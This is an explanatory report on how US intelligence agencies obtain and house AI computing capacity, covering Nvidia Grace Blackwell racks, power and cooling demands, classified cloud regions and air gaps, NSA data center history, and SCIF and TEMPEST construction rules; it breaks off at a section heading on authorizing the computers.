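# Power, liquid cooling and classified cloud capacity for Nvidia Grace Blackwell in US intelligence agencies

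## The basics of superchips, racks and classified clouds

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy advanced AI chips for US intelligence agencies. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint, *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, unnamed current and former officials said that part of the money was for data centers able to power and liquid-cool Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip. Buying these chips also requires construction because of how much electricity they draw and where the agencies have to put them.

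### What a GPU does when a model runs

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and instructions for using them. Its developer sets the weights during training. When someone uses the finished model, software first splits their text into tokens, which imec, a Belgian research institute, describes as chunks made of words, parts of words, spaces or punctuation. The computer then combines the tokens with the weights, through a great many multiplications and additions, to predict the next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A one-page reply takes several hundred of these passes.

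Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit language models because they can perform the same operation on many numbers at once. An ordinary central processor (CPU) has perhaps a few dozen cores, each good at complicated and varied instructions, while a GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires much the same calculation for every pixel, and language models need similar calculations.

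However, memory often limits the speed of a reply more than arithmetic does. CLOVA (2025), the AI arm of the Korean internet company Naver, attributes this to the GPU having to read the model's parameters again for every new token, along with a cache of intermediate results from the conversation so far. Glenn K. Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, likewise finds that generating tokens depends more on memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves out of memory) than on computing power. So a GPU's memory capacity and bandwidth both matter.

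A model with a trillion parameters is too large for one GPU. If each parameter is stored in one byte, the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes. A Grace Blackwell superchip has 372 gigabytes of GPU memory according to Nvidia's product page, or 186 for each of its two GPUs, so the weights alone need six GPUs. The cache also needs room. Baseten's *GPU Architecture*, a chapter from a company that hosts AI models, recommends headroom of at least 50 percent on top of the weights, which brings the total to at least 1,500 gigabytes, or nine GPUs. The trillion is only an illustration, because developers of the leading models mostly don't disclose their models' sizes.

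Spreading the model across more than six GPUs also makes it faster. Each GPU can read about 8 terabytes a second, so six need at least 21 milliseconds to read the 1,000 gigabytes of weights once, which caps a single reply at roughly 48 tokens a second. Seventy-two GPUs, each holding a smaller slice, could in principle read the same weights in under 2 milliseconds. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which changes these figures. Real systems also fall well short of the theoretical speed because GPUs that share a model lose time exchanging data. Each computes part of an intermediate result and needs the others' parts before it can continue, so slow connections leave expensive chips idle.

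### The superchip and the rack

Nvidia's Grace Blackwell products are largely meant to reduce that waiting. The GB200 superchip is a module that joins one Grace CPU to two Blackwell GPUs over a short, fast link, so programs can treat the memory of all three as a common pool. "Superchip" is Nvidia's word for this sort of pairing, and the company also used it for the previous generation, Grace Hopper, which joined a Grace CPU to a Hopper GPU.

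A rack is the tall metal cabinet in which data centers mount their computers. In most data centers, the machines in a rack can work independently, but the GB200 NVL72 rack is more like one large computer. It holds 36 superchips, with a total of 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs, and switches that connect every GPU to every other over NVLink, Nvidia's own fast connection. According to Nvidia's engineers, NVLink runs at 1.8 terabytes a second for each GPU, more than 14 times the speed of PCIe Gen5, the standard way to attach a GPU to a server.

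Nvidia often calls the rack a single giant GPU. The name fairly describes how fast the parts communicate, but each GPU still has its own memory, and software still has to divide the model among them. Nvidia projects that the rack will run a 1.8-trillion-parameter model 30 times as fast per GPU as its earlier H100 chips, which it tested in servers of eight joined by a slower network. The projection covers one workload that Nvidia chose, and some of the gain comes from storing numbers in four bits rather than from the links between GPUs.

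At the 2024 launch, Nvidia's Ian Buck told DCD, a data-center trade publication, that the rack could support a model of 27 trillion parameters. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of GPU memory, which at half a byte per parameter would hold almost exactly that many, with no room for the cache. With Baseten's headroom, the limit drops to about 18 trillion.

It therefore makes sense for an agency to buy whole racks. Nvidia also sells smaller Grace Blackwell systems, but a buyer who wants 72 GPUs working on one model at full speed has to power and cool them all in one cabinet.

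### Kilowatts, gigawatts and heat

A watt measures the rate at which something uses energy. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt a thousand kilowatts and a gigawatt a thousand megawatts. A kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household bill, is the energy used at a rate of one kilowatt for one hour. The average US residential customer bought 10,791 kilowatt-hours in 2022, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *How much electricity does an American home use?* That averages 1.2 kilowatts over the 8,760 hours of a year.

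One NVL72 rack runs at 125 to 135 kilowatts, by the specifications of Supermicro, a manufacturer that builds it. A single cabinet therefore draws about as much as a hundred homes. The larger units follow from there:

| IT power | Average US homes | NVL72 racks, if nothing else drew power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilowatt | just under 1 | less than 1 percent of a rack |
| 1 megawatt | about 800 | 7 or 8 |
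| 1 gigawatt | about 800,000 | about 7,700 |

IT power is the electricity that the computers need. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses the term in this sense and excludes the power used for cooling. It estimates a whole facility's peak demand by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, so a site with a gigawatt of total supply may have only 710 to 830 megawatts for its computers. As of November 2026, the largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracks had an estimated 1,037 megawatts of IT power, more than the city of San Diego's average use of about 800 megawatts. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

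All of this electricity turns into heat. A processor pushes current through billions of tiny switches, and their resistance turns the electrical energy into heat. The data sent over the network carries away a negligible amount of energy, so a rack that draws 130 kilowatts gives off 130 kilowatts of heat for as long as it runs. That is about as much as 87 portable room heaters, from a rack the size of a wardrobe. If the cooling fails, the chips have to slow down or stop. In a Grace Blackwell rack, liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips carries away most of the heat, which the building then has to get rid of.

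Because the power going into a site reliably equals the heat coming out, Epoch AI can estimate the IT power from the cooling equipment visible outside when it does not know which chips the site holds. Power and cooling also constrain the people who run such machines. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, said in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that he had never expected to spend so much of his time thinking about power and water.

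### Classified data, cloud regions and the air gap

Intelligence agencies face the same physics as commercial AI companies, but they also have to keep most of their data away from commercial data centers. Under Executive Order 13526, officials classify information by the harm they would expect from its unauthorized disclosure. They mark it Confidential if they expect damage to national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage". Everything else is Unclassified, though some of it is sensitive and subject to other controls.

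These levels apply to computers as well as documents. A system may hold information only up to the level for which the government has accredited, or formally approved, it. Cloud providers, which rent out the use of their computers over a network, have therefore built separate systems for separate levels. They group their data centers into regions and divide each region into several availability zones, kept apart so that a failure in one need not stop the others. A classified region is one reserved for Secret or Top Secret work.

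The New York Times reports that the agencies run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS describes its Top Secret cloud as completely isolated, physically and in its network, with support staff who are US citizens holding security clearances. AWS also has a Secret cloud, accredited at Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's category for cloud systems that hold Secret data. AWS advertises that Top Secret cloud customers can start hundreds or thousands of servers in minutes, which can be true only of servers already installed there. An analyst with Top Secret files can use only the GPUs installed in the Top Secret regions, whereas a business that finds no free GPUs in one commercial region can often rent them in another.

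An air gap provides this isolation. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives the standard definition: the two systems have no physical connection, and data moves between them only by hand, under human control, as when a person carries a disk from one computer to another. An encrypted line or a strict firewall would not qualify, because data could still cross without anyone carrying it.

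This rules out the normal way of using a commercial model, in which users send questions over the internet to a data center that the developer controls or rents. Users behind an air gap cannot send questions out, so someone must bring a copy of the model's weights to computers on the classified side that are large enough to run it. Each new version requires another delivery, and the developer's engineers cannot log in remotely to repair a fault.

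Los Alamos did this in 2025. That May, according to Vox, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then among the company's most advanced models. Staff installed them on Venado, a supercomputer with about 3,480 Nvidia superchips. By the end of August the machine was on a classified network and running o3, as Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced. Because the same GPUs could not serve classified and unclassified networks at once, the move cut off unclassified research projects that had been using Venado. That was one of the main reasons the laboratory planned two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science.

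Microsoft had chosen the cloud a year earlier. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reported that the company had spent 18 months putting a model based on GPT-4 into an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies, work that included overhauling an existing supercomputer in Iowa. The model could read files but not learn from them, so that secrets in one user's question would not appear in a later answer. When Microsoft announced the model, it was already answering questions, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it.

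### The chain from chip to usable capacity

An agency that wants to run a large commercial model on classified data needs seven things in the same place:

1. Chips of a generation that can run the model. This need not be the newest: Venado runs o3 on Grace Hopper superchips.
2. A complete rack, with the switches, power supplies and cooling parts that make the chips work as one machine.
3. An electrical supply, which means both enough power from the grid or a generator and the equipment inside the building to bring it to each cabinet.
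4. Cooling that can remove the same number of kilowatts, continuously.
5. A building that the government has accredited for work at the right level.
6. An isolated network that links the machines to the people cleared to use them.
7. The model itself, installed on the classified side and approved for use there.

The scarcest of chips, racks, electricity and cooling limits how much computing a site can run. Suppose a site has 100 racks on order, 10 megawatts of IT power and cooling for 5 megawatts. If each rack draws 130 kilowatts, the electricity would support 76 racks and the cooling 38, so the site can run only 38, and buying more chips would not change that. Without accreditation and the network, the site has no classified capacity, however many racks are running. An announcement that a company has bought chips, or that a site has secured a gigawatt, is therefore evidence about only one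 of these requirements.

OpenAI made a similar argument four days after the New York Times report. In a letter to congressional leaders, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, urged the government to secure a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy infrastructure and technical operators. OpenAI stands to gain from such spending, which is a reason for caution about his proposal, but his list is sound. It includes operators, who are easy to overlook when counting equipment and who need clearances to work on classified systems.

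Lehane also pointed out that models improve over months, while new computing capacity takes much longer to field. Work on the links can overlap, but the site can't open for classified use until the slowest is finished. Vox reported that the working life of a supercomputer at Los Alamos used to be five or six years and is now three to five. A building whose power and cooling suit one generation of racks will therefore probably have to house another well before the building wears out.

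## 2006 to 2024: from agency data centers short of power to commercial classified clouds

In 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, could not install two new supercomputers because its headquarters was running short of electricity. It responded by building bigger electrical plants and new data centers. From 2013 the intelligence agencies also rented computing from Amazon and its competitors, which built isolated clouds for them.

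### The shortage at Fort Meade

On August 6, 2006, the Baltimore Sun reported a power shortage at the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade, an Army base in Maryland (Gorman, 2006, *NSA risking electrical overload*). The article relied on about half a dozen current and former officials who spoke anonymously. They said the agency had foreseen the shortage in the late 1990s but never made it a priority, and that some equipment was already getting too little cooling. Estimates of how long the agency could carry on ranged from two months to just under two years.

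By then the NSA had already been forced to move its most urgent work to another state, according to an internal agency article leaked by Edward Snowden and reported in The Intercept's *Meltdown Showed Extent of NSA Surveillance* (2019). During a heat wave, problems at the local utility, Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE), brought down servers and communications around the headquarters. At midnight on August 1 the NSA handed its round-the-clock watch center over to a backup at Fort Gordon, Georgia, for the first time, and took it back four hours later.

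How much power the local grid could supply is less clear. BGE told Gorman that the area had adequate capacity, though it would not discuss the NSA. Her sources said the bottleneck was in the wiring of the main complex and in the substation serving it, which reduced the high voltage of transmission lines to a level that buildings could use. Adding capacity to that substation was difficult, and BGE said a new one took 18 to 30 months to design, permit and build.

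Washington Examiner's *The NSA is Powerless* (2007), which summarized a later Sun article, reported that the NSA campus was drawing 65 to 75 megawatts in early 2007 and was expected to need another 10 to 15 by the autumn. The Examiner printed these figures as megawatt-hours, but they make sense only as megawatts. A supply of 65 to 75 megawatts would run 500 to 580 of today's NVL72 racks if nothing else on the campus used power.

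In the meantime the agency rationed electricity. It raised the temperature in its buildings by two degrees in the summer of 2006 and considered buying generators and retiring decades-old computers. The following winter it scheduled rolling brownouts and left some offices unheated, so staff typed in gloves, according to The Register's *Sweaty spooks feel the heat as NSA runs short of juice* (2007). The agency also diverted money from intelligence work without asking permission, which angered its overseers in Congress.

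Most of this came from unnamed officials, and the NSA had called an earlier article about power outages inaccurate and misleading in a letter to the Sun (NSA, 2003). But in its *Military Construction, Defense-Wide FY 2009 Budget Estimates* (2008), the agency told Congress that its main substations were "well beyond their useful life" and reported unacceptable outages every year. This supports the Sun's account of the shortage, but the two-month estimate proved wrong, since the headquarters kept operating.

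The permanent repair took far longer than BGE's estimate for a substation. It began with a $31 million budget request, only to move old cables, pipes and drains off the site of a new utility plant on the south side of the campus. Further work went through a year of environmental review, which began with a notice in the Federal Register (2008). NSA's *Final Environmental Impact Statement for the Proposed Utilities Upgrade Project* (2009) then proposed a second substation, on the north side, that could deliver roughly 50 megawatts. It also proposed enough diesel generators to raise backup power from 17.6 megawatts at the existing southern plant to between 107 and 117 across both plants. The planners dropped a central chilled-water plant because it depended on a campus expansion that nobody had yet approved, so buildings kept their own chillers.

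The tender for the northern plant, published only in June 2011, allowed 1,326 days for the work and put the cost at $100 million to $250 million (SAM Daily, 2011). If construction had started at once, it would have run until early 2015, more than eight years after the Sun's article. Funding, environmental review and site clearance took up much of the time between the article and the tender. Gorman reported that contractors on one NSA project away from the headquarters had upgraded their own electrical supply in four months, though that supply met only a small part of the agency's demand.

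### The Utah Data Center

The NSA also expanded in places with more power. According to The Intercept, new facilities in Texas, Hawaii, Georgia and Utah have shared the load since 2006. The largest was in Bluffdale, Utah. Deseret News' *Big Brother is coming* (2009) linked the planned facility to the power shortage at Fort Meade. The Wall Street Journal's *Meltdowns Hobble NSA Data Center* (2013) reported that the agency chose the site largely because electricity there was cheap and abundant.

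The NSA planned its Utah data center in two stages. In *NSA Military Construction, Utah Datacenter FY 2010 Budget Estimates*, dated May 2009, it asked for a "technical load" (apparently IT power) of 30 megawatts and enough supporting infrastructure to expand to 65. The construction tender, as summarized in HigherGov's *Utah Data Center* (2010), specified the full 65 megawatts. Only 100,000 of about a million square feet of building space would hold computers, and much of the rest had to go to the equipment and staff that kept them running.

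Published costs for the NSA's Utah data center vary. The agency's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011) gave the lowest figure. DatacenterDynamics (DCD) had earlier put the two stages at $1.6 billion, and *Utah Data Center*, an undated graphic with figures from the Army Corps of Engineers, put the total at $2 billion. The estimates may differ partly because they cover different things. For its new building in Georgia, for instance, the NSA budgeted $341 million for construction and listed $109 million of equipment separately.

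The graphic is also a source for the widely repeated figure of 1.7 million gallons of water a day, but it lists this as the amount the center can pump, which may be more than it uses. A rough calculation suggests that normal use is lower. Evaporating a gallon of water absorbs about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. Computers drawing 65 megawatts give off 1.56 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day, so removing it all by evaporation would take about 620,000 gallons. Cooling towers need extra water to flush out minerals, and the chillers add heat of their own, but neither would normally bring the total near 1.7 million.

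The graphic lists about 60,000 tons of cooling equipment. A ton of cooling capacity removes about 3.5 kilowatts of heat, so the equipment could remove about 210 megawatts, more than three times what the computers would produce. Spare chillers could explain part of the excess, but the number may be wrong.

Electrical faults delayed the opening. The Journal reported ten "meltdowns" in the 13 months to October 2013. These were arc faults, in which current jumps through the air between conductors and can produce enough heat to melt equipment. Data Center Knowledge, a trade publication, summarized the Journal's findings, reporting that each fault caused up to $100,000 of damage and that contractors had spent more than 50,000 hours investigating them. KSL's *NSA's Utah Data Center nearing final inspection* reported that the NSA had confirmed electrical failures during testing.

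Officials disagreed about the cause. The Army Corps of Engineers, which oversaw construction, said its team had identified the problem and the contractor was correcting it. TheBlaze's *NSA's New Data Center Has Suffered 10 Meltdowns in 13 Months* (2013) reported both that statement and another government assessment, which found that eight of the failures still had no conclusive explanation and that the contractor's proposed changes were inadequate. A specialist Corps team also reported that the project had bypassed normal quality controls to save time, according to KSL's *Electrical failures confirmed at NSA data center*. The builders finished in May 2014, 14 months after the original target, and had presumably brought the faults under control by then, though that does not establish what caused them.

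Utah had plenty of electricity, but the equipment for distributing it inside the site delayed the project. If the specialist team was right, rushing the work made the delay longer.

### How much power each rack could draw

The NSA built another large data center at Fort Meade. NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for Computing Center* (2013) announced the High Performance Computing Center-2, due in 2016. Data Center Knowledge's *NSA Building $860 Million Data Center in Maryland* described plans for 60 megawatts of power, 70,000 square feet of equipment space, and both air-cooled and liquid-cooled machines. The agency was therefore planning for some liquid cooling more than a decade before the $9 billion request.

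The public documents for these buildings do not give a limit in kilowatts per rack. The Utah budget request specifies only a power density suited to the high-performance computers of the day. Dividing the power by the floor area, then multiplying by an assumed floor area per rack, gives an estimated average. AIwire's *NSA Uses Wastewater To Cool Massive Datacenter* (2014) assumed ten square feet per rack and estimated about 7,000 racks for the Fort Meade center. Ten square feet is little more than the footprint of the cabinet, so twenty-five, which leaves room for aisles, is probably more realistic.

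| | Utah | Fort Meade computing center |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing | 65 megawatts | 60 megawatts |
| Equipment floor | 100,000 square feet | 70,000 square feet |
| Average per square foot | 650 watts | about 860 watts |
| Inferred average per rack, at 10 square feet | 6.5 kilowatts | 8.6 kilowatts |
| Inferred average per rack, at 25 square feet | 16 kilowatts | 21 kilowatts |

The last two rows are estimates and could be too high or too low. If the 65 megawatts in Utah also had to cover cooling, as the graphic's description of the substation might suggest, the true average there was lower. At Fort Meade, the liquid-cooled machines may have drawn several times the average while ordinary storage racks drew much less. The builder Kiewit's web page *High Performance Computer Center (HPCC) 2* describes floors raised 36 inches and a dedicated chiller plant and substation, but gives no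 power figure for individual cabinets.

An NVL72 rack draws 130 kilowatts, six to twenty times these averages. In Utah, one rack would use the power planned for 200 square feet of floor. The immediate difficulty would be delivering that much power to a single cabinet and removing the heat, rather than total power, since the site's 65 megawatts could in principle supply 500 racks.

### The CIA's contract and the first classified regions

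While contractors were tracing faults in Utah, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was arranging to rent computing. On February 14, 2013, it awarded AWS a contract for commercial cloud services (C2S). The CIA had judged AWS's proposal far superior to IBM's and worth a higher price, according to an opinion of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. Washington Technology's *GAO sheds light on IBM-Amazon CIA battle* (2013) reported that AWS had bid $148 million a year and IBM $94 million.

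IBM protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews disputes over federal contracts. In *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), the GAO upheld part of the protest because it found the CIA's price comparison unreasonable. The CIA then invited new bids, AWS sued to keep its award, and the court ruled for AWS that October. Press reports valued the contract at $600 million, some over four years and others over ten. AWS's bid comes to $592 million over four years, so the $600 million probably covers the first four years of a contract that could run for ten.

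AWS opened its first Top Secret region in 2014, less than two years after the award. The Utah center had taken five years from budget request to completion, but AWS may have had less to build. According to CRN's *Amazon Wins $600 Million CIA Cloud Deal As IBM Withdraws Protest*, AWS was to build a version of its public cloud inside the CIA's own data center. If so, the building, power and cooling may well have already been in place, and the CIA may have continued to provide them.

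In 2017 AWS added a Secret region, which was also open to government customers outside the intelligence agencies. In 2021 it added a second Top Secret region in the western United States, which it says is more than 1,000 miles from the first. At that distance, a single storm or grid failure is unlikely to stop both. Fort Gordon provided similar backup, since it could take over when power failed in Maryland. AWS announced a western Secret region in 2025.

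In November 2020 the CIA moved from a single cloud supplier to five, choosing AWS, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle for the Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E) contract, the successor to C2S. C2E would run for 15 years, serve all 17 intelligence agencies and be worth tens of billions of dollars, according to Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020). Nextgov's *CIA Awards Secret Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Contract* (2020) reported that the five companies would compete for individual orders at levels up to Top Secret. Competition was limited at first because only AWS was approved at every level the agencies needed.

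At least four of the five now offer Top Secret cloud services. Microsoft opened its Top Secret cloud in 2021, and Oracle and Google had announced approvals by 2024. Google's approval covers an air-gapped version of its cloud that can run at the customer's site, where the customer may still have to find enough power. None of the four publishes how many GPUs it has at this level, so counting providers is a poor way to estimate how much computing is available.

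The NSA held its own competition, under the code name WildandStormy. It chose AWS in 2021, and Microsoft protested. The GAO sustained the protest that October in *Microsoft Corporation* (2021). The NSA reevaluated the proposals and chose AWS again in 2022, for a contract thought to be worth up to $10 billion, as MeriTalk's *AWS Locks Up NSA Cloud Deal After Protest* reported. The contract is part of the NSA's Hybrid Compute Initiative. According to ITPro's *NSA awards secretive $10bn ‘WildandStormy’ cloud contract to AWS*, the agency was looking to move away from its own computing sites and was examining which data could go to a commercial cloud. The word "Hybrid" suggests that it meant to keep some of those sites running.

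### Paying for capacity in advance

Where the provider owns the building, it has to find the site, the substation and the chillers, so an agency that needs more computing no longer has to put a utility plant in its construction budget and wait for an environmental review. The provider still has to do most of the same work, but it builds data centers all the time and can start before any one customer asks.

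The change also made the facilities harder to study from outside. The number of diesel generators the NSA proposed for Fort Meade in 2009 is public because the agency had to justify them in public. The companies do not publish the power, cooling or rack densities of their classified regions, so any figure for the kilowatts per rack those buildings were designed to support is a guess based on commercial practice.

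Agencies that rented cloud capacity still had to plan ahead. Much of the appeal of a public cloud is elasticity, the ability to add machines when busy and give them up afterwards. This works because the provider has many customers whose busy periods mostly fall at different times. An isolated region has few customers, and the provider cannot meet their peaks with machines from outside the air gap.

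A simple calculation gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose that each customer uses 100 GPUs on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much its use swings) of 100, and that the swings are unrelated. They then partly cancel out, so the swing in total demand grows only with the square root of the number of customers. If the provider wants enough GPUs to cover average demand plus two standard deviations, it needs:

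- For 10,000 customers, 1,000,000 GPUs for average use and 20,000 spare, an extra 2 percent.
- For 16 customers, 1,600 GPUs for average use and 800 spare, an extra 50 percent.

Intelligence agencies would probably do worse than this, because an international crisis makes many of them busy at once. If the demand of all 16 rose and fell together, the provider would need 3,200 spare GPUs, twice the number in average use. These inputs are invented, but whatever their values, a small, isolated group of users has to keep more idle machines per user than a large one or accept queues at the busiest times.

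A cloud provider can sell spare hours in a public region cheaply to other businesses, but in a Top Secret region it can sell them only to other cleared users, who may not need them. Somebody still has to pay for the idle machines, so the provider has good reason to want a commitment before it fills a classified hall with expensive GPUs. It can also take the risk itself, as Amazon offered to do on a large scale with its $50 billion plan of 2025.

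C2E alone did not supply such a commitment, because it is an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, which sets the terms on which agencies may buy and leaves the amounts to later orders. The tens of billions of dollars were an estimate of what agencies might spend over 15 years. Until an agency places an order and has the money to pay for it, the provider cannot be sure that anyone will use additional racks.

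That money usually comes through the annual federal budget, which agencies prepare about a year before they can spend it. They can shift funds during the year within limits set by Congress, but a large purchase of new chips is hard to fit into a budget written for something else. The agencies drew up their requests for fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023, largely in the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

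## What a data center must satisfy before it can hold classified work

An agency cannot use a new hall for classified computing until one government official has accredited the building and another has authorized the computer system inside it. Suppose, for example, that a cloud company wants to add a hall to a campus it owns in the United States, fill it with Nvidia racks and rent them to intelligence agencies.

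### The rules in force

The company first has to know what kind of information the hall will hold. Much intelligence is Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which agencies divide into compartments and show only to people they have approved for each one. SCI requires special facilities, while "collateral" areas can hold other Secret and Top Secret material (Society of American Military Engineers [SAME], 2024).

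The basic rule for SCI comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies. Under ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), known as Directive 705, agencies may process, store, use or discuss SCI only in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF) that the government has already accredited. This rule applies to server halls as well as conference rooms.

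The head of an agency grants the accreditation, usually through a named accrediting official. An agency can waive some requirements if it documents a mission need, but ODNI does not let the accrediting official sign the waiver. A SCIF accredited without a waiver is also open to other agencies, which matters for a cloud meant to serve all of them.

The details are in version 1.5.1 of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC)'s *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). Trade sources disagree about how current this version is. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) describes a new edition with mandatory radio shielding. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026) describes a January 2025 memorandum that gave all SCIFs until the end of 2028 to meet Directive 705. But *ICD 705 POA&M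 Rescission* (Cushman & Wakefield, 2026) reports that NCSC withdrew its demand for compliance plans on May 4, 2026, that version 1.5.1 still applies and that a revision is coming.

The last account is the most specific, and it fits ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). Contractors and officials discuss security rules at these meetings, and in March 2026 the contractors were still waiting for a new standard. A company that began designing a data hall that summer therefore had to build to the existing standard while expecting a new one.

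### The site and the builders

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center advises builders to coordinate with the accrediting official on security before they design anything, order materials or sign contracts. A site security manager then writes a construction security plan, which the official has to approve before the company awards the construction contract.

The official looks at who occupies the rest of the building and the neighboring buildings, and may ask for extra protection if a hostile country has diplomats nearby. If the campus has a fence with controlled gates, or its own guard force, the official may count this as "security in depth" and accept lighter walls and a slower response to alarms, which can make the hall cheaper. Many commercial campuses already have similar protections.

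For a SCIF in the United States, the center prefers American companies that employ US citizens, but also allows permanent residents. If other foreigners work on the site, the official must make sure the plan deals with the risk. The domestic rules do not require every builder to hold a security clearance. The rules for sites abroad are stricter, and in the riskier countries only Americans with Top Secret clearances may close up the walls and finish the rooms.

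Someone could hide a listening device or transmitter where nobody will find it later, so the plan can include identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections, and the official can send trained technicians to watch the work. Buying a prefabricated hall does not avoid this. The center warns that manufacturers' claims that modular structures need no modification may be inaccurate.

### Walls, doors and alarms

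The walls are fairly ordinary. The center distinguishes closed storage, where staff lock classified material in safes when they leave, from open storage, where they can leave it out. A running rack can't be locked in a safe, so a server hall would presumably count as open storage. With security in depth, the suggested wall is three layers of ⅝-inch wallboard on studs, with sound insulation. Without security in depth, the builder adds steel mesh or half-inch plywood. Existing brick or concrete of equal strength is also acceptable.

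The floor and ceiling have to be as strong as the walls, and the suggested walls run from the true floor to the true ceiling. Data centers often have raised floors and false ceilings with enough space for a person to crawl through, so a partition that stops at the raised floor would leave a way in underneath.

A SCIF has one main entrance, with an approved combination lock, a deadbolt and an electronic or mechanical access control. Every other perimeter door needs an alarm, and emergency exits need one active around the clock. A roll-up door for moving racks must be made of steel of at least 18 gauge and bolted from the inside on both sides.

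When nobody is inside, motion sensors and door switches protect the hall. The alarm system must be independent of the fire and water alarms, have 24 hours of backup power and give no more than one false alarm per section in 30 days. Some motion sensors react to moving warm air, so those in a hall full of fans may need to be chosen and placed carefully. Guards must respond within 15 minutes, or within five if the site lacks security in depth. If the alarm system fails, people with SCI access must occupy the hall, or guards must watch the outside, until it works again.

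The company also needs people who are allowed to enter. Visitors without SCI access, such as outside cooling technicians, normally need an escort. New staff may have to wait for clearances. According to ISOO's minutes, the Defense Department's vetting service had a backlog of 3,000 cases at the level used for Top Secret clearances and 9,000 at the level used for Secret.

### Pipes, ducts and cables

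Anything that passes through the perimeter could let a person in or a signal out. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center tells builders to minimize these penetrations, which is easier in an office than in a data center.

| What crosses the perimeter | Rule for a SCIF | Effect on a data hall |
|---|---|---|
| Power cables | Should enter at a single point | Conflicts with the common practice of bringing in two supplies by separate routes |
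| Air ducts | Need steel bars or grilles if the opening exceeds 96 square inches, unless one side is under six inches | Applies to nearly every main duct |
| Metal pipes | May need grounding or a section that does not conduct electricity | Includes coolant pipes |
| Utilities for other areas | May not cross the SCIF without approved safeguards | Pipes and cables for neighboring halls may have to go around |
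| Alarm cables | Need encryption or sealed steel conduit outside the SCIF | Adds work if the guards sit in another building |
| Spare conduits | Allowed if the builder fills and caps them | Leaves room for later expansion |

The limit of 96 square inches for ducts, about ten inches by ten, is low for a data center. Removing one megawatt of heat from the hall with air that warms by 12°C takes about 69 cubic meters of air a second. At a duct speed of five meters a second, the openings would have to total nearly 14 square meters, more than 200 times the limit. Ducts over the limit need bars at least half an inch thick, with welds every six inches, and a hatch through which inspectors can see them. A hall that recirculates its air and sends the heat out by pipe avoids most of these ducts but needs more pipes.

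None of these rules forbids a large data center, but ducts and pipes are easier to move on a drawing than in a working building, where moving them can mean shutting down the machines they serve.

### TEMPEST

Metal pipes get special treatment because they can carry data out of the building. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals as its currents switch, and these signals can vary with the data. They can also travel along power cables, pipes and other conductors. Someone outside the building with a sensitive receiver may be able to reconstruct some of the data. TEMPEST is the government's name for this problem and for the measures against it.

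A government specialist, the Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, reviews the plans and recommends protection. The simplest protection is distance. In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver 100 meters away picks up a hundredth of the power it would at 10 meters. The specialist considers the "inspectable space", the area around the equipment where eavesdropping is impractical or where the authorities could find and remove an eavesdropper. If signals would still be too strong at the edge of that space, Version 1.5.1 calls for radio protection at the specialist's direction. A hall in the middle of a large campus may need less shielding than one beside a public road.

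Shielding surrounds the equipment with metal, which reflects and absorbs radio waves. A shield that lets through a millionth of the power weakens the signal as much as moving the receiver a thousand times farther away. For some rooms, foil behind the wallboard is enough. Gaps weaken any shield, so a heavily shielded room needs conductive seals on its doors and metal honeycomb over its air openings. Honeycomb cells half an inch wide and several times as deep block waves well below about 12 gigahertz. The security bars that keep people out of a duct can't replace the honeycomb, because short radio waves pass through their six-inch gaps.

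Power-line filters protect the power cables by passing the supply current, which alternates 60 times a second, and blocking the much faster signals that travel with it. In a large hall drawing ten megawatts at 480 volts, a common voltage inside US data centers, the filters have to handle about 12,000 amperes on each of the supply's three conductors. Network links are easier to protect because optical fiber does not conduct electricity.

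In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* names NSA 94-106 and the 705 specifications as the documents SCIF designers cite most often. A company can't use either to determine in advance how much shielding a particular hall of GPUs will need. Thousands of chips running at once produce overlapping signals, which should be harder to untangle than a single computer's, but the specialist may still want protection.

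Contractors worry that meeting the requirements is becoming more expensive. In ISOO's minutes, an industry representative warned that a new government tool for assessing TEMPEST risk tended to rate every case as high. INSA, an association for the intelligence industry, complains that agencies have been reviewing older SCIFs against updated standards without explaining those standards clearly. Both speak for companies that must pay for the changes, so they may overstate the problem.

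### Authorizing the computers

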